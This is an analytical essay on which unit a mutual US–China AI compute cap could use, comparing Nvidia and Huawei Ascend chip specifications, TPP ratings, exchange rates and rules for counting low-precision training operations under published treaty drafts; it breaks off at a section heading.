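# Choosing the unit for a mutual AI compute cap when the United States and China run different chips

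## What a mutual compute cap is and what its unit must do

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A mutual compute cap is an agreement in which two states, here the United States and China, each accept a limit on how much of this computing power they may use or own. American data centres run largely on processors from the US company Nvidia, while China is building up its own supply, chiefly Huawei's Ascend processors. Because these chips differ, the unit chosen for the limit can favour one side, and two stocks of chips that are equal in one unit can be far apart in another.

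Such treaties limit computation because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because it correlates reasonably well with the capability of the resulting system and tracks cost. Most people who draft them would rather limit capability directly. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, and by then a dangerous one already exists. Outsiders can also monitor the chips. MIRI's full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), bases its case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised and that frontier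 development takes thousands of them.

The correlation between computation and capability is loose, as MIRI concedes. Better data and better algorithms produce a more capable system from the same computation. MIRI cites one estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of fixed size would achieve in two years what takes nine times as much computation today. This is a reason to revise the number in a treaty, but it doesn't determine which unit the number should be in.

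No US–China compute cap exists as of early December 2026. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese announcement. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American version, along with a warning from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The arrangement covers model testing and serious incidents but does not commit either country to slowing development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When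 the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no limit on compute among the results and puts their next meeting in Miami in mid-December.

### From a single operation to a data centre

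The smallest unit of compute that anyone counts is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP means a total number of these operations, such as all the arithmetic in one training run. FLOP/s means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip or cluster. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but writers on AI often don't distinguish them.

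Nvidia's H100, the chip most of this literature uses as its yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real workloads never reach that peak, and the share of it that a workload achieves is called its utilization.

The "16-bit" in that figure is the number format, or precision, which specifies how many binary digits represent each number and how the chip uses them. BF16 has 16 bits, FP8 has 8 and FP4 has 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so a speed stated without a format is ambiguous by a factor of about two on this chip alone.

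American export controls deal with this through a rating called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = the highest value, over all the formats a chip supports, of (dense operations per second, in trillions) × (bits per number)

"Dense" means the count leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. For the H100, the 16-bit calculation is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit calculation gives nearly the same result, since the speed doubles and the bit length halves. A chip with unusually fast 8-bit arithmetic would get its rating from the 8-bit calculation instead.

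An H100-equivalent is computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s. Measured by TPP, a chip rated at 7,912 counts as half an H100. The term is convenient but ambiguous, because it does not specify which property to compare. A chip with half the H100's arithmetic speed might have three quarters of its memory speed, so it would count as half an H100 by arithmetic speed and three quarters of one by memory speed. Every unit for a cap implies an exchange rate, which is the number of chips of one type that the unit counts as equal to one chip of another type, even if the treaty does not state that rate.

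A chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic. Data centres buy accelerators, which are packages that hold one or more dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between that memory and the arithmetic units. If it is low, the arithmetic units have to wait for data. This often happens when a finished model is answering users, because the chips must reread the model's stored numbers for each new fragment of text.

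Large models also need many chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough that they work almost as one machine. Traffic between domains goes over a slower network. Two fleets with the same total FLOP/s can therefore differ in how much of it they can use on a single model.

### What a cap can limit

A treaty can cap the total arithmetic in any one training run, measured in FLOP. It can cap the computing capacity that a state, company or site holds, measured in FLOP/s, H100-equivalents or a physical quantity such as the number of chips. Or it can cap how much capacity each state adds in a year.

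A cap on training runs does not limit how many chips a state owns. A state could own ten million chips, obey the rule for years and then break it within days. A cap on total capacity covers every use of the chips, but enforcing it requires finding all of them first. A cap on yearly additions requires monitoring only new production, and it leaves existing stocks alone. Suppose one state holds seven million H100-equivalents and the other one million, and each may add a million a year. If no chips wear out, the ratio falls from 7:1 to 2:1 after five years, although the absolute lead is still six million.

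Capacity and training totals are tied together by simple arithmetic:

largest run (FLOP) = rated capacity (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a rated 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, a figure chosen for illustration, it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Limiting a site to this capacity would therefore limit a ninety-day run (7.8 million seconds) to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same site passes 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest prohibition proposed in the main drafts, in about three days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site of this size draws about 10 megawatts, and that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above that level but may miss those below it. A cap on training runs without a limit on capacity would therefore depend on inspectors learning of a breach within days.

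MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes every chip delivers 989 trillion operations per second throughout, which is its full 16-bit speed or about half its 8-bit speed. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, the run would take five years. The assumed number format and utilization change the answer by years, and the draft's limit on unmonitored chips rests on calculations like this.

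### The published drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI by treaty and found that four state thresholds. One is the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Prohibited training run | Run that needs a licence or monitoring | Limit on speed or capacity |
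|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | above 10²⁴ FLOP | above 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10²⁵ FLOP | none stated | none stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10²⁰ |

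The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already over their limit, though they would let people keep using existing models. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but their speed limits differ. A cluster running at full speed would take more than three years to reach that total under the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path*, and under four months at the 10²⁰ FLOP/s allowed by *Keep the Future Human*. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore constrain developers long before the total did.

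The drafts rarely specify how to compare unlike chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the FLOP/s limits without a number format. A limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100s if inspectors count 16-bit operations and about 5,000 if they count 8-bit ones, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit need not reduce the number of Chinese chips allowed by the same proportion. The MIRI draft goes further than the others by including a rule for counting operations and a definition of a cluster, but MIRI lists FLOP accounting among the matters that need more precise work. Koopmanschap and Barten make their analysis independent of accelerator type, which is reasonable for studying how to find hidden data centres, but negotiators have to account for chip type when they write down what each side may keep.

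### Four tests for a unit

The unit for a mutual cap should track AI capability, so that more of it means more ability to train or run powerful systems, at least while algorithms stay the same. MIRI argues for counting training operations largely on this basis, but it notes that researchers understand the link much better for initial training than for later refinement of a model or for the computation a model uses while answering.

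Equal amounts of the unit should also give the two sides about equal ability. Suppose each side holds chips rated at a total of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but one side gets 40% utilization and the other 25%. In ninety days, the first can complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second a run of 1.9 × 10²⁵. A cap on rated speed would treat the sides as equal, though the first could do about 60% more computation. No unit will be exactly right, because the relative performance of two chips depends on the job. Memory bandwidth may determine it when a model is serving users, and arithmetic speed when the model is being trained. The practical questions are how large the error is and whether it favors the same side for every important job.

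Each country must be able to measure the other's compute in the chosen unit. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has so far traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific facilities, although it worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. Inspectors with access could do far better, but they would still find some quantities easier to measure than others. A meter on the supply line gives a building's power draw, whereas the number format used in last month's calculations can be found only in the operator's records and on the chips.

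The unit should also be hard to game. Once a treaty counts something, engineers have a reason to get more AI out of each unit counted. If the treaty counts chips, they will build bigger chips, and if it counts 16-bit operations, they will move work to 8 bits. The side with the stronger chip industry will probably do this faster, so a unit that was fair to both sides at signing can later favor that side.

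These tests conflict. The number of training operations is closely related to capability, but it is difficult for outsiders to observe. They can observe electrical power, though it gives little indication of how much arithmetic the chips perform with it.

None of the tests determines how much compute each state should have. That ratio is a political question, and a better unit would not settle it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that in 2027 the installed compute in the United States will be seven times what Chinese firms can use if Washington takes a transactional line on technology controls, and twelve times if it enforces them strictly. At a ratio of seven, an equal cap set at the Chinese level would switch off six sevenths of American capacity, while a cap that froze current shares would keep China far behind. Salib and Goldstein's *How to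 Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues, plausibly, that China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place.

But the unit can distort whatever ratio the parties agree on. Suppose they agree on two to one in America's favour, and the unit credits Chinese chips with one and a half times the work they do. China then reaches its ceiling with two thirds of the capacity the negotiators intended, and the real ratio is three to one. An error in the opposite direction would favour China and be just as easy to miss. Each government therefore has a motive to argue for the unit that undercounts its own chips, and to present the choice as a technical one.

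## Describing the two fleets before comparing them

The comparison has to begin with the specifications of each side's chips, because how badly a unit distorts the agreed ratio depends on what those chips can do. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance, with larger and faster memory. The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, followed in 2025, and its successor, Rubin, is now in full production. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018, followed by the 910 in 2019 and the 910B in 2022. The 910C, its main product in 2025, puts two dies in one package. In the 950 series, Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the last. The 960 is due in 2027.

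The table gives peak speeds for one chip, in trillions of dense operations per second.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 1,980 | none | 15,824 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 1,980 | none | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 288 (268 usable) | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 |
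| Ascend 910C (speed estimated) | 752 to 800 | none | none | 12,032 to 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR (top grade) | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 7,776 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT (top grade) | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 8,752 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 (announced) | about 1,000 (estimated) | 2,000 | 4,000 | about 16,000 (estimated) | 288 | 8 to 9.6 |

### Reading the makers' figures

Nvidia publishes many of its figures per server and mixes dense speeds with sparse ones, which include the gain from skipping zeros. For a server with eight B300s, Nvidia lists 144 petaFLOP/s sparse and 108 dense in FP4 (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second). For FP8 and BF16 it lists only the sparse figures, 72 and 36, with a footnote that the dense speeds are half as high. The table divides the dense server figures by eight to get the speed of each chip. Using the sparse FP4 figure instead would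 give the B300 18,000 teraFLOP/s rather than 13,500. Rubin's advertised 50 petaFLOP/s is also sparse, and the dense figure is 35.

Even Nvidia's own figures for a chip can differ. Its June 2026 data sheet listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, but its product page for the 72-chip Rubin rack now lists 19.2 TB/s, 13% less. The B300's performance also depends on the version, and the one in Nvidia's large racks reaches about 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4.

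Huawei's figures are harder to interpret because each chip comes in several grades. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives round numbers for the 950 series of 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4. Huawei's later white paper lists the grades, which differ in how many cores work, and the table shows the top ones. A Huawei cabinet with 64 950DTs delivers 114.1 petaFLOP/s in FP4, or 1,783 trillion FLOP/s per chip, while an eight-chip Huawei server delivers 12.48 petaFLOP/s, or 1,560 trillion per chip. Both use a version with 96 GB of memory instead of 144. The name "950DT" therefore covers chips that differ by 29% in speed and 50% in memory, and a treaty that lists it as one item would have to specify the grade. The same is true of the 950PR, since the Atlas 350 card described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) uses a slower grade with 112 GB.

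The two companies also count different things. An Ascend core contains a matrix unit, which multiplies whole blocks of numbers and does most of the AI arithmetic, and vector units, which handle numbers element by element. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei counted only the matrix units in the peak speed of the first 910 but added the vector units for the 910B. This change accounted for 20 trillion of the advertised improvement of 80 trillion operations per second. For one model, the 910B3, Huawei's count is 313 trillion in FP16, whereas *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing, lists 295 trillion for the matrix units alone.

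The 950 figures also include the vector units. The 64-chip cabinet is rated at 31.1 petaFLOP/s in 16 bits, 58.8 in 8 and 114.1 in 4. Matrix speed should double at each step, but these ratings rise by slightly less. Subtracting 3.4 petaFLOP/s from each for the vector units leaves 27.7, 55.4 and 110.7, which double almost exactly. The same correction takes the top 950DT from 547 to about 486 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and from 2,007 to about 1,946 in FP4. Nvidia's figures cover only its matrix units, so a like-for-like comparison would lower the 950DT's figures by 11% in BF16 and 3% in FP4.

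The figures for the 910C are the least certain. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its speed at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)* gives 800 trillion. Xu's figure of up to 300 petaFLOP/s for 384 chips works out to 781 trillion per chip, which could be either number after rounding. The number of working cores probably explains the gap. CSET calculates an Ascend chip's speed by multiplying 8,704 operations per cycle per core by the number of cores and the clock speed. Huawei's system paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), reports 24 matrix cores on each of the 910C's two dies, which gives 752 trillion at 1.8 GHz, the clock speed of some 910B models. Two dies of the fastest 910B, with 25 cores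 each, would give 800 trillion, and early Huawei documents did specify 50 cores for the best 910C. The system paper's performance results also imply an 8-bit speed of about 1,500 trillion, twice the 752 trillion figure, so the lower figure is the better guess for the chips in use.

Xu promised that the 960 would have double the 950's computing power, memory and bandwidth, which would put its bandwidth at 8 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 9.6 TB/s instead. Huawei has not stated a BF16 speed for the 960, so the table uses double the 950's speed.

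### Number formats and memory

The 910C has no native FP8 support. It handles 8-bit work as integers (INT8), which are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers are closer together near zero and farther apart as they grow. The CloudMatrix384 paper found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, served in INT8, was about as accurate as the developer's own service across 16 benchmarks. This is good evidence that INT8 works for serving a finished model, but much weaker evidence that it works for training one. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, by Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, found that INT8 suits data in a narrow range and that floating-point formats do better when values vary widely.

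Nvidia has nearly abandoned fast integer arithmetic. The B300's dense INT8 speed is only about 190 trillion operations per second, an eighth of the speed of Huawei's 910C. A unit defined as "8-bit operations" would have to specify integer or floating-point, because one 910C counts as eight B300s in INT8.

The 950 series adds the FP8, MXFP4 and HiF8 formats. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format in which each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor, which lets four bits cover a useful range. HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit format, and Xu said it is nearly as precise as FP16 and as fast as FP8. The 960 will add a 4-bit counterpart, HiF4, which Zhao and colleagues found avoids the collapse in accuracy that occurs with 4-bit integers. Nvidia has its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, so the FP4 column compares two formats that are the same length but not interchangeable.

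The 950PR and 950DT share a die but differ in memory. Huawei built the PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It built the DT for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, where the bottleneck is often memory bandwidth. In FP4 the top DT is only an eighth faster than the top PR, but its memory bandwidth is two and a half times as high. The PR has half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Epoch AI attributes the PR's low bandwidth to China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and thinks the chip probably uses a cheaper type of memory, although Huawei markets it as HBM. The two chips would count almost equally under a cap on arithmetic, and a cap on HBM might not cover the PR at all.

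### The exchange rate

For any unit and any pair of chips, the exchange rate follows from one division:

exchange rate = units in one B300 ÷ units in one 950DT

These two chips are a suitable pair to compare because the 950DT is the version Huawei designed for training, and the B300 belongs to one of the two generations that make up most of Nvidia's output this year. The Ascend 950 may also soon matter for frontier training, since DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026) carried a report in November that DeepSeek plans to use it as the main training hardware for its V5 model.

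If a treaty counts chips, the rate is one 950DT per B300. If it counts FP4 speed, the rate is 13,500 ÷ 2,007, or about 6.7. Epoch AI gets 6.75 from Huawei's rounded 2 petaFLOP/s, and leaving out the vector units gives 6.9. The rate rises to 7.6 and 8.7 for the slower grades of 950DT. A cap equal to one million B300s would therefore allow China one million 950DTs if the treaty counts chips, or about 6.7 million of the top grade if it counts FP4 speed. The rates for the other candidate units appear below with each unit.

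An exchange rate between the two chips is fair to the extent that it matches the real difference in work. Suppose that one B300 does as much useful work as five 950DTs (an illustrative figure). A cap that counts FP4 speed would then let China keep 6.7 chips for every B300, giving it about a third more capacity than the United States. A cap that counts chips would let it keep only one, giving it a fifth of the US capacity.

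### An older chip with a higher rating

TPP rates Huawei's newer 950DT about 30% lower than the 910C, even though the 950DT has more memory, 25% more bandwidth and supports formats the 910C lacks. The 950DT scores 547 × 16 = 8,752 in BF16, 1,034 × 8 = 8,272 in FP8 and 2,007 × 4 = 8,028 in FP4, so its rating is about 8,750. The 910C scores 800 × 16 = 12,800, or 12,032 with the lower speed estimate.

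This is partly because Huawei put less silicon into the 950, and partly because of the TPP formula. Under that formula, a format of half the length raises a chip's rating only if it more than doubles the chip's speed. The 950DT's shorter formats don't do this, but the B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which raises its rating from 36,000 to 54,000.

The ranking is right for 16-bit arithmetic, where the 910C is 37% faster than the 950DT even on the lower estimate. In 4-bit work the 950DT is faster, at 2,007 trillion operations per second, because the 910C has to use 8-bit integers and reaches only about 1,500 trillion. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but it also converts Huawei's output into H100-equivalents by TPP, which makes a 910C worth at least 0.76 of an H100 and a 950DT worth 0.55.

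Under a cap measured in TPP, China could retire 100,000 910Cs (at the lower estimate) and install about 137,000 950DTs without changing its counted total. Together, the new chips would have the same 16-bit speed as the ones they replaced, but their peak speed on 4-bit work would be more than 80% higher and their total memory bandwidth about 70% higher.

### What else the fleets contain

Comparing only Nvidia and Huawei simplifies both fleets. American companies also run Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor* (Peddie) lists all three among the Ascend's competitors. In China, Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba and Baidu design their own accelerators, and CSET has tracked more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese organisations. A treaty would need a rating for each of these chips that either side uses in large numbers. The 950DT is not typical of Huawei's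 production either, since Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR and that the 910C still outnumbers the 950DT.

The larger complication is that many of the chips in China are Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, which it had weakened to comply with American export rules. They wrote in mid-2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's lead there has shrunk considerably since, according to DIGITIMES, but chips already installed stay in service for years.

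These chips reduce the effect of any error in the unit. If the unit credited every Chinese chip with one and a half times its real work, as in the earlier example, China would get a third less capacity than intended. If the unit made that error only for Ascend chips, and they made up half of China's counted total, China would get a sixth less than intended.

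## Counting training operations when number formats differ

A cap on training operations can apply to any mix of chips because it limits the arithmetic in a run, but different chips often do that arithmetic in different number formats. A run on Ascend 910Cs will mostly use BF16, while the same run on B300s could use FP8 or FP4. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether an 8-bit or a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and their choice can change how much one side may train by a factor of two or three.

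### Estimating the operations in a run

Developers estimate the total instead of tallying each operation. The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which companies use to work out whether they have crossed the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. One method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

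Parameters are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications that each layer needs. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one works out how to correct the layer's own parameters. Each requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so the three together take six operations.

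The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Putting all 30 billion into the formula would overstate the operation count about tenfold, so a treaty would have to specify active parameters.

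The other method starts from the hardware, with the same arithmetic that gave a site's largest possible run:

operations = chips × time (seconds) × peak speed × utilization

For a dense model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the model formula gives 6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If the developer trained it on 1,000 H100s for 21 days in BF16 at 40% utilization, the hardware formula gives 1,000 × (1.81 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4, which is also 7.2 × 10²³.

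The two results match because the example assumes the right utilization. Real estimates can differ widely, as they probably do for one of the Commission's own examples, a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The model formula gives that total only if the developer used about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest data set among the Commission's other examples. Either the real utilization was much lower than 50% or the chip-hours included other work.

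The hardware method also depends on the number format, because it uses the chip's peak speed in that format. Suppose inspectors know that 1,000 B300s ran for ten days at 40% utilization. The total was 7.8 × 10²³ operations if the work was in BF16, 1.6 × 10²⁴ in FP8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ in FP4. Without knowing the format, they couldn't tell whether the run broke a cap of 10²⁴. The model formula doesn't depend on the format, but inspectors would need the developer's records of the model and its training data to use it.

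### Rules for short formats

A treaty can count every operation as one, whatever its format. It can weight each operation by its length, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Or it can convert everything to a reference format, normally 16-bit, at rates that the parties agree. For a run that mixes formats, each total is a sum over the formats used:

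equal count = sum of operations

bit-weighted count = sum of (operations × bits ÷ 16)

converted count = sum of (operations × agreed rate)

The agreed conversion rate could be based on chip speeds. A B300 performs six FP4 operations in the time it needs for one BF16 operation, so each FP4 operation would count as a sixth of a BF16 operation. But Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives a ratio of four for the GB200, an earlier chip of the same generation, so identical arithmetic would count differently on two Nvidia products. This kind of rate effectively turns the cap into a limit on chip time, since faster operations count for proportionally less. The rate could instead reflect how much an operation contributes to the finished model, which would have to be measured through training experiments.

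In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues count either the operations' FP16 equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. If the conversion follows bit length, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FP8 operations has an FP16 equivalent of 10²⁴, so the higher total is used. The total is used for every format shorter than 16 bits, because the FP16 equivalent is always lower. The rule therefore never reduces the count for low precision, but it does increase the count for high precision. For example, 10²⁴ operations in 32 bits would count as 2 × 10²⁴.

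The draft doesn't specify how to calculate the FP16 equivalent, or whether to compare it with the actual number of operations for the whole run or for each operation. Suppose 90% of a run's operations are in FP8 and 10% are in FP32. If the comparison is for the whole run, the FP16 equivalent is 65% of the total, so the total applies because it is larger. If the comparison is for each operation, the FP32 work counts double and the result is 110% of the total. The difference is small for AI training, which uses little 32-bit arithmetic, but a treaty annex would have to specify the method.

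Existing laws count every operation as one. The European Commission tells providers to count this way regardless of floating-point precision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and does not weight them by format. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

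The word "integer" would matter in a treaty with China, because the 910C does its 8-bit work in integers. A cap on floating-point operations alone could, if read literally, exclude INT8 training. Otherwise these laws are a limited precedent. A company that crosses their thresholds takes on duties such as publishing a safety framework, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two causes modest harm, while the same error under a mutual cap would double the amount of training one side may do.

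### The same cap on two fleets

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and both sides want to train the 12-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on as many tokens as possible. China trains it in BF16 on 910Cs, and the United States trains it in FP8 or FP4 on B300s.

An FP4 run is never entirely in FP4. Linear layers hold most of a model's parameters, and Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in BF16. If the layers are about equal in size, the average bit weight of such a run is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.37 instead of 0.25. The table gives the permitted training data in trillions of tokens. It ignores the other parts of the model, which also stay in higher precision, and treats the FP8 run as entirely FP8.

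| Counting rule | BF16 on Ascend 910C | FP8 on B300 | FP4 on B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation as one (EU, California, New York) | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Higher of FP16 equivalent and total (MIRI) | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Weighted by bits | 13.9 | 27.8 | 37.5 |
| Converted by B300 speed | 13.9 | 27.8 | 46.3 |

Weighting operations by bits would let the United States, training in FP4, do 2.7 times as much training as China, and converting by speed would let it do 3.3 times as much. The advantage comes from owning chips that compute quickly in short number formats. China could gain part of it by using the Ascend 950 series, or by training in INT8 on the 910C. Agrusa and colleagues list several INT8 training methods, but developers would have to show that these work for large models on Huawei's hardware.

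If every operation counts as one regardless of format, both sides get the same number of tokens, but the American run finishes much sooner. At 40% utilization, 1,000 910Cs would need about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations in BF16. The same number of B300s would need just over six days in FP8 and just under four in the FP4 mixture. Over a year, the B300s could complete about 95 of these runs using the FP4 mixture, while the 910Cs could complete nine or ten in BF16.

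### What a 4-bit operation is worth

Whether equal counting is fair depends on how much a model learns from a low-precision operation. If a model learned only a quarter as much from a 4-bit operation as from a 16-bit one, a bit-weighted count would be right and the MIRI rule would overcount American developers' 4-bit operations fourfold.

Researchers measure how much a short format worsens a model by training the model twice on the same data, once in the short format and once in a longer one, and comparing the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. Agrusa and colleagues describe earlier work, called Quartet, which used scaling laws to explain the difference. In that account, rounding errors in computing the output act as if the model were smaller, and systematic errors in the corrections act as if it had less training data.

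*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports the longest of the 4-bit runs. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Benchmark results were mixed. The FP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It was ahead in multilingual tasks (80.2% against 77.9%) and behind in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), a gap that Nvidia suspects may be noise. By the model formula, this run took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it is good evidence for a cap of 10²⁴ but much weaker evidence for the caps of 10²⁷ in some other drafts.

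The comparison with FP8 doesn't show how FP8 compares with BF16, though Nvidia notes that developers have widely adopted FP8. Agrusa and colleagues compared FP4 with BF16 directly, on a trillion tokens. With an improved recipe, the final gap between the two formats was just under 1.2% for a dense model of 8 billion parameters and just under 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe.

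Both teams had to keep about 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that recipes that ended up weaker often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Negotiators could therefore easily get a conversion rate wrong if they based it on short experiments.

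The loss gaps can be turned into a rough value per operation. Suppose loss falls in proportion to the number of operations raised to the power 0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration. Then:

value relative to the comparison run = (1 + loss gap)⁻²⁰

A gap of 0.81% gives a value of 0.85, a gap of 1.2% gives 0.79 and a gap of 1.5% gives 0.74. So an average operation in these FP4 runs is worth about three quarters or more of an operation in its comparison run. Bit weighting would count it at 0.37, which would be right only if the gap were about 5%. In large runs, loss may fall more slowly as operations increase, and the same gap would then mean a bigger shortfall. Even so, equal counting is much more accurate than bit weighting.

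Equal counting slightly overstates the FP4 user's compute. If an FP4 operation is worth 0.8 of a BF16 operation, a fair rule would allow the American developer 17.4 trillion tokens instead of 13.9 trillion. But that developer can avoid the overstatement by switching to BF16, and 1,000 B300s would still finish in 13 days, a third of the time the 910Cs need. The overstatement is also within the 30% error that the European Commission already allows in providers' estimates.

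Under bit weighting, the side without short formats has no comparable way to avoid its disadvantage. Developers also have a strong reason to mix formats to lower their count. Nvidia found that switching from FP4 to BF16 for the last phase of training reduces the loss gap. If that phase is the final fifth of the run, the bit-weighted count is still only half of what it would be if all operations counted equally. Under the same cap, the developer could do twice as much training as a BF16 user, with little loss in quality. Inspectors would also have to establish which layers ran in which format and when.

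### Two 4-bit formats, two results

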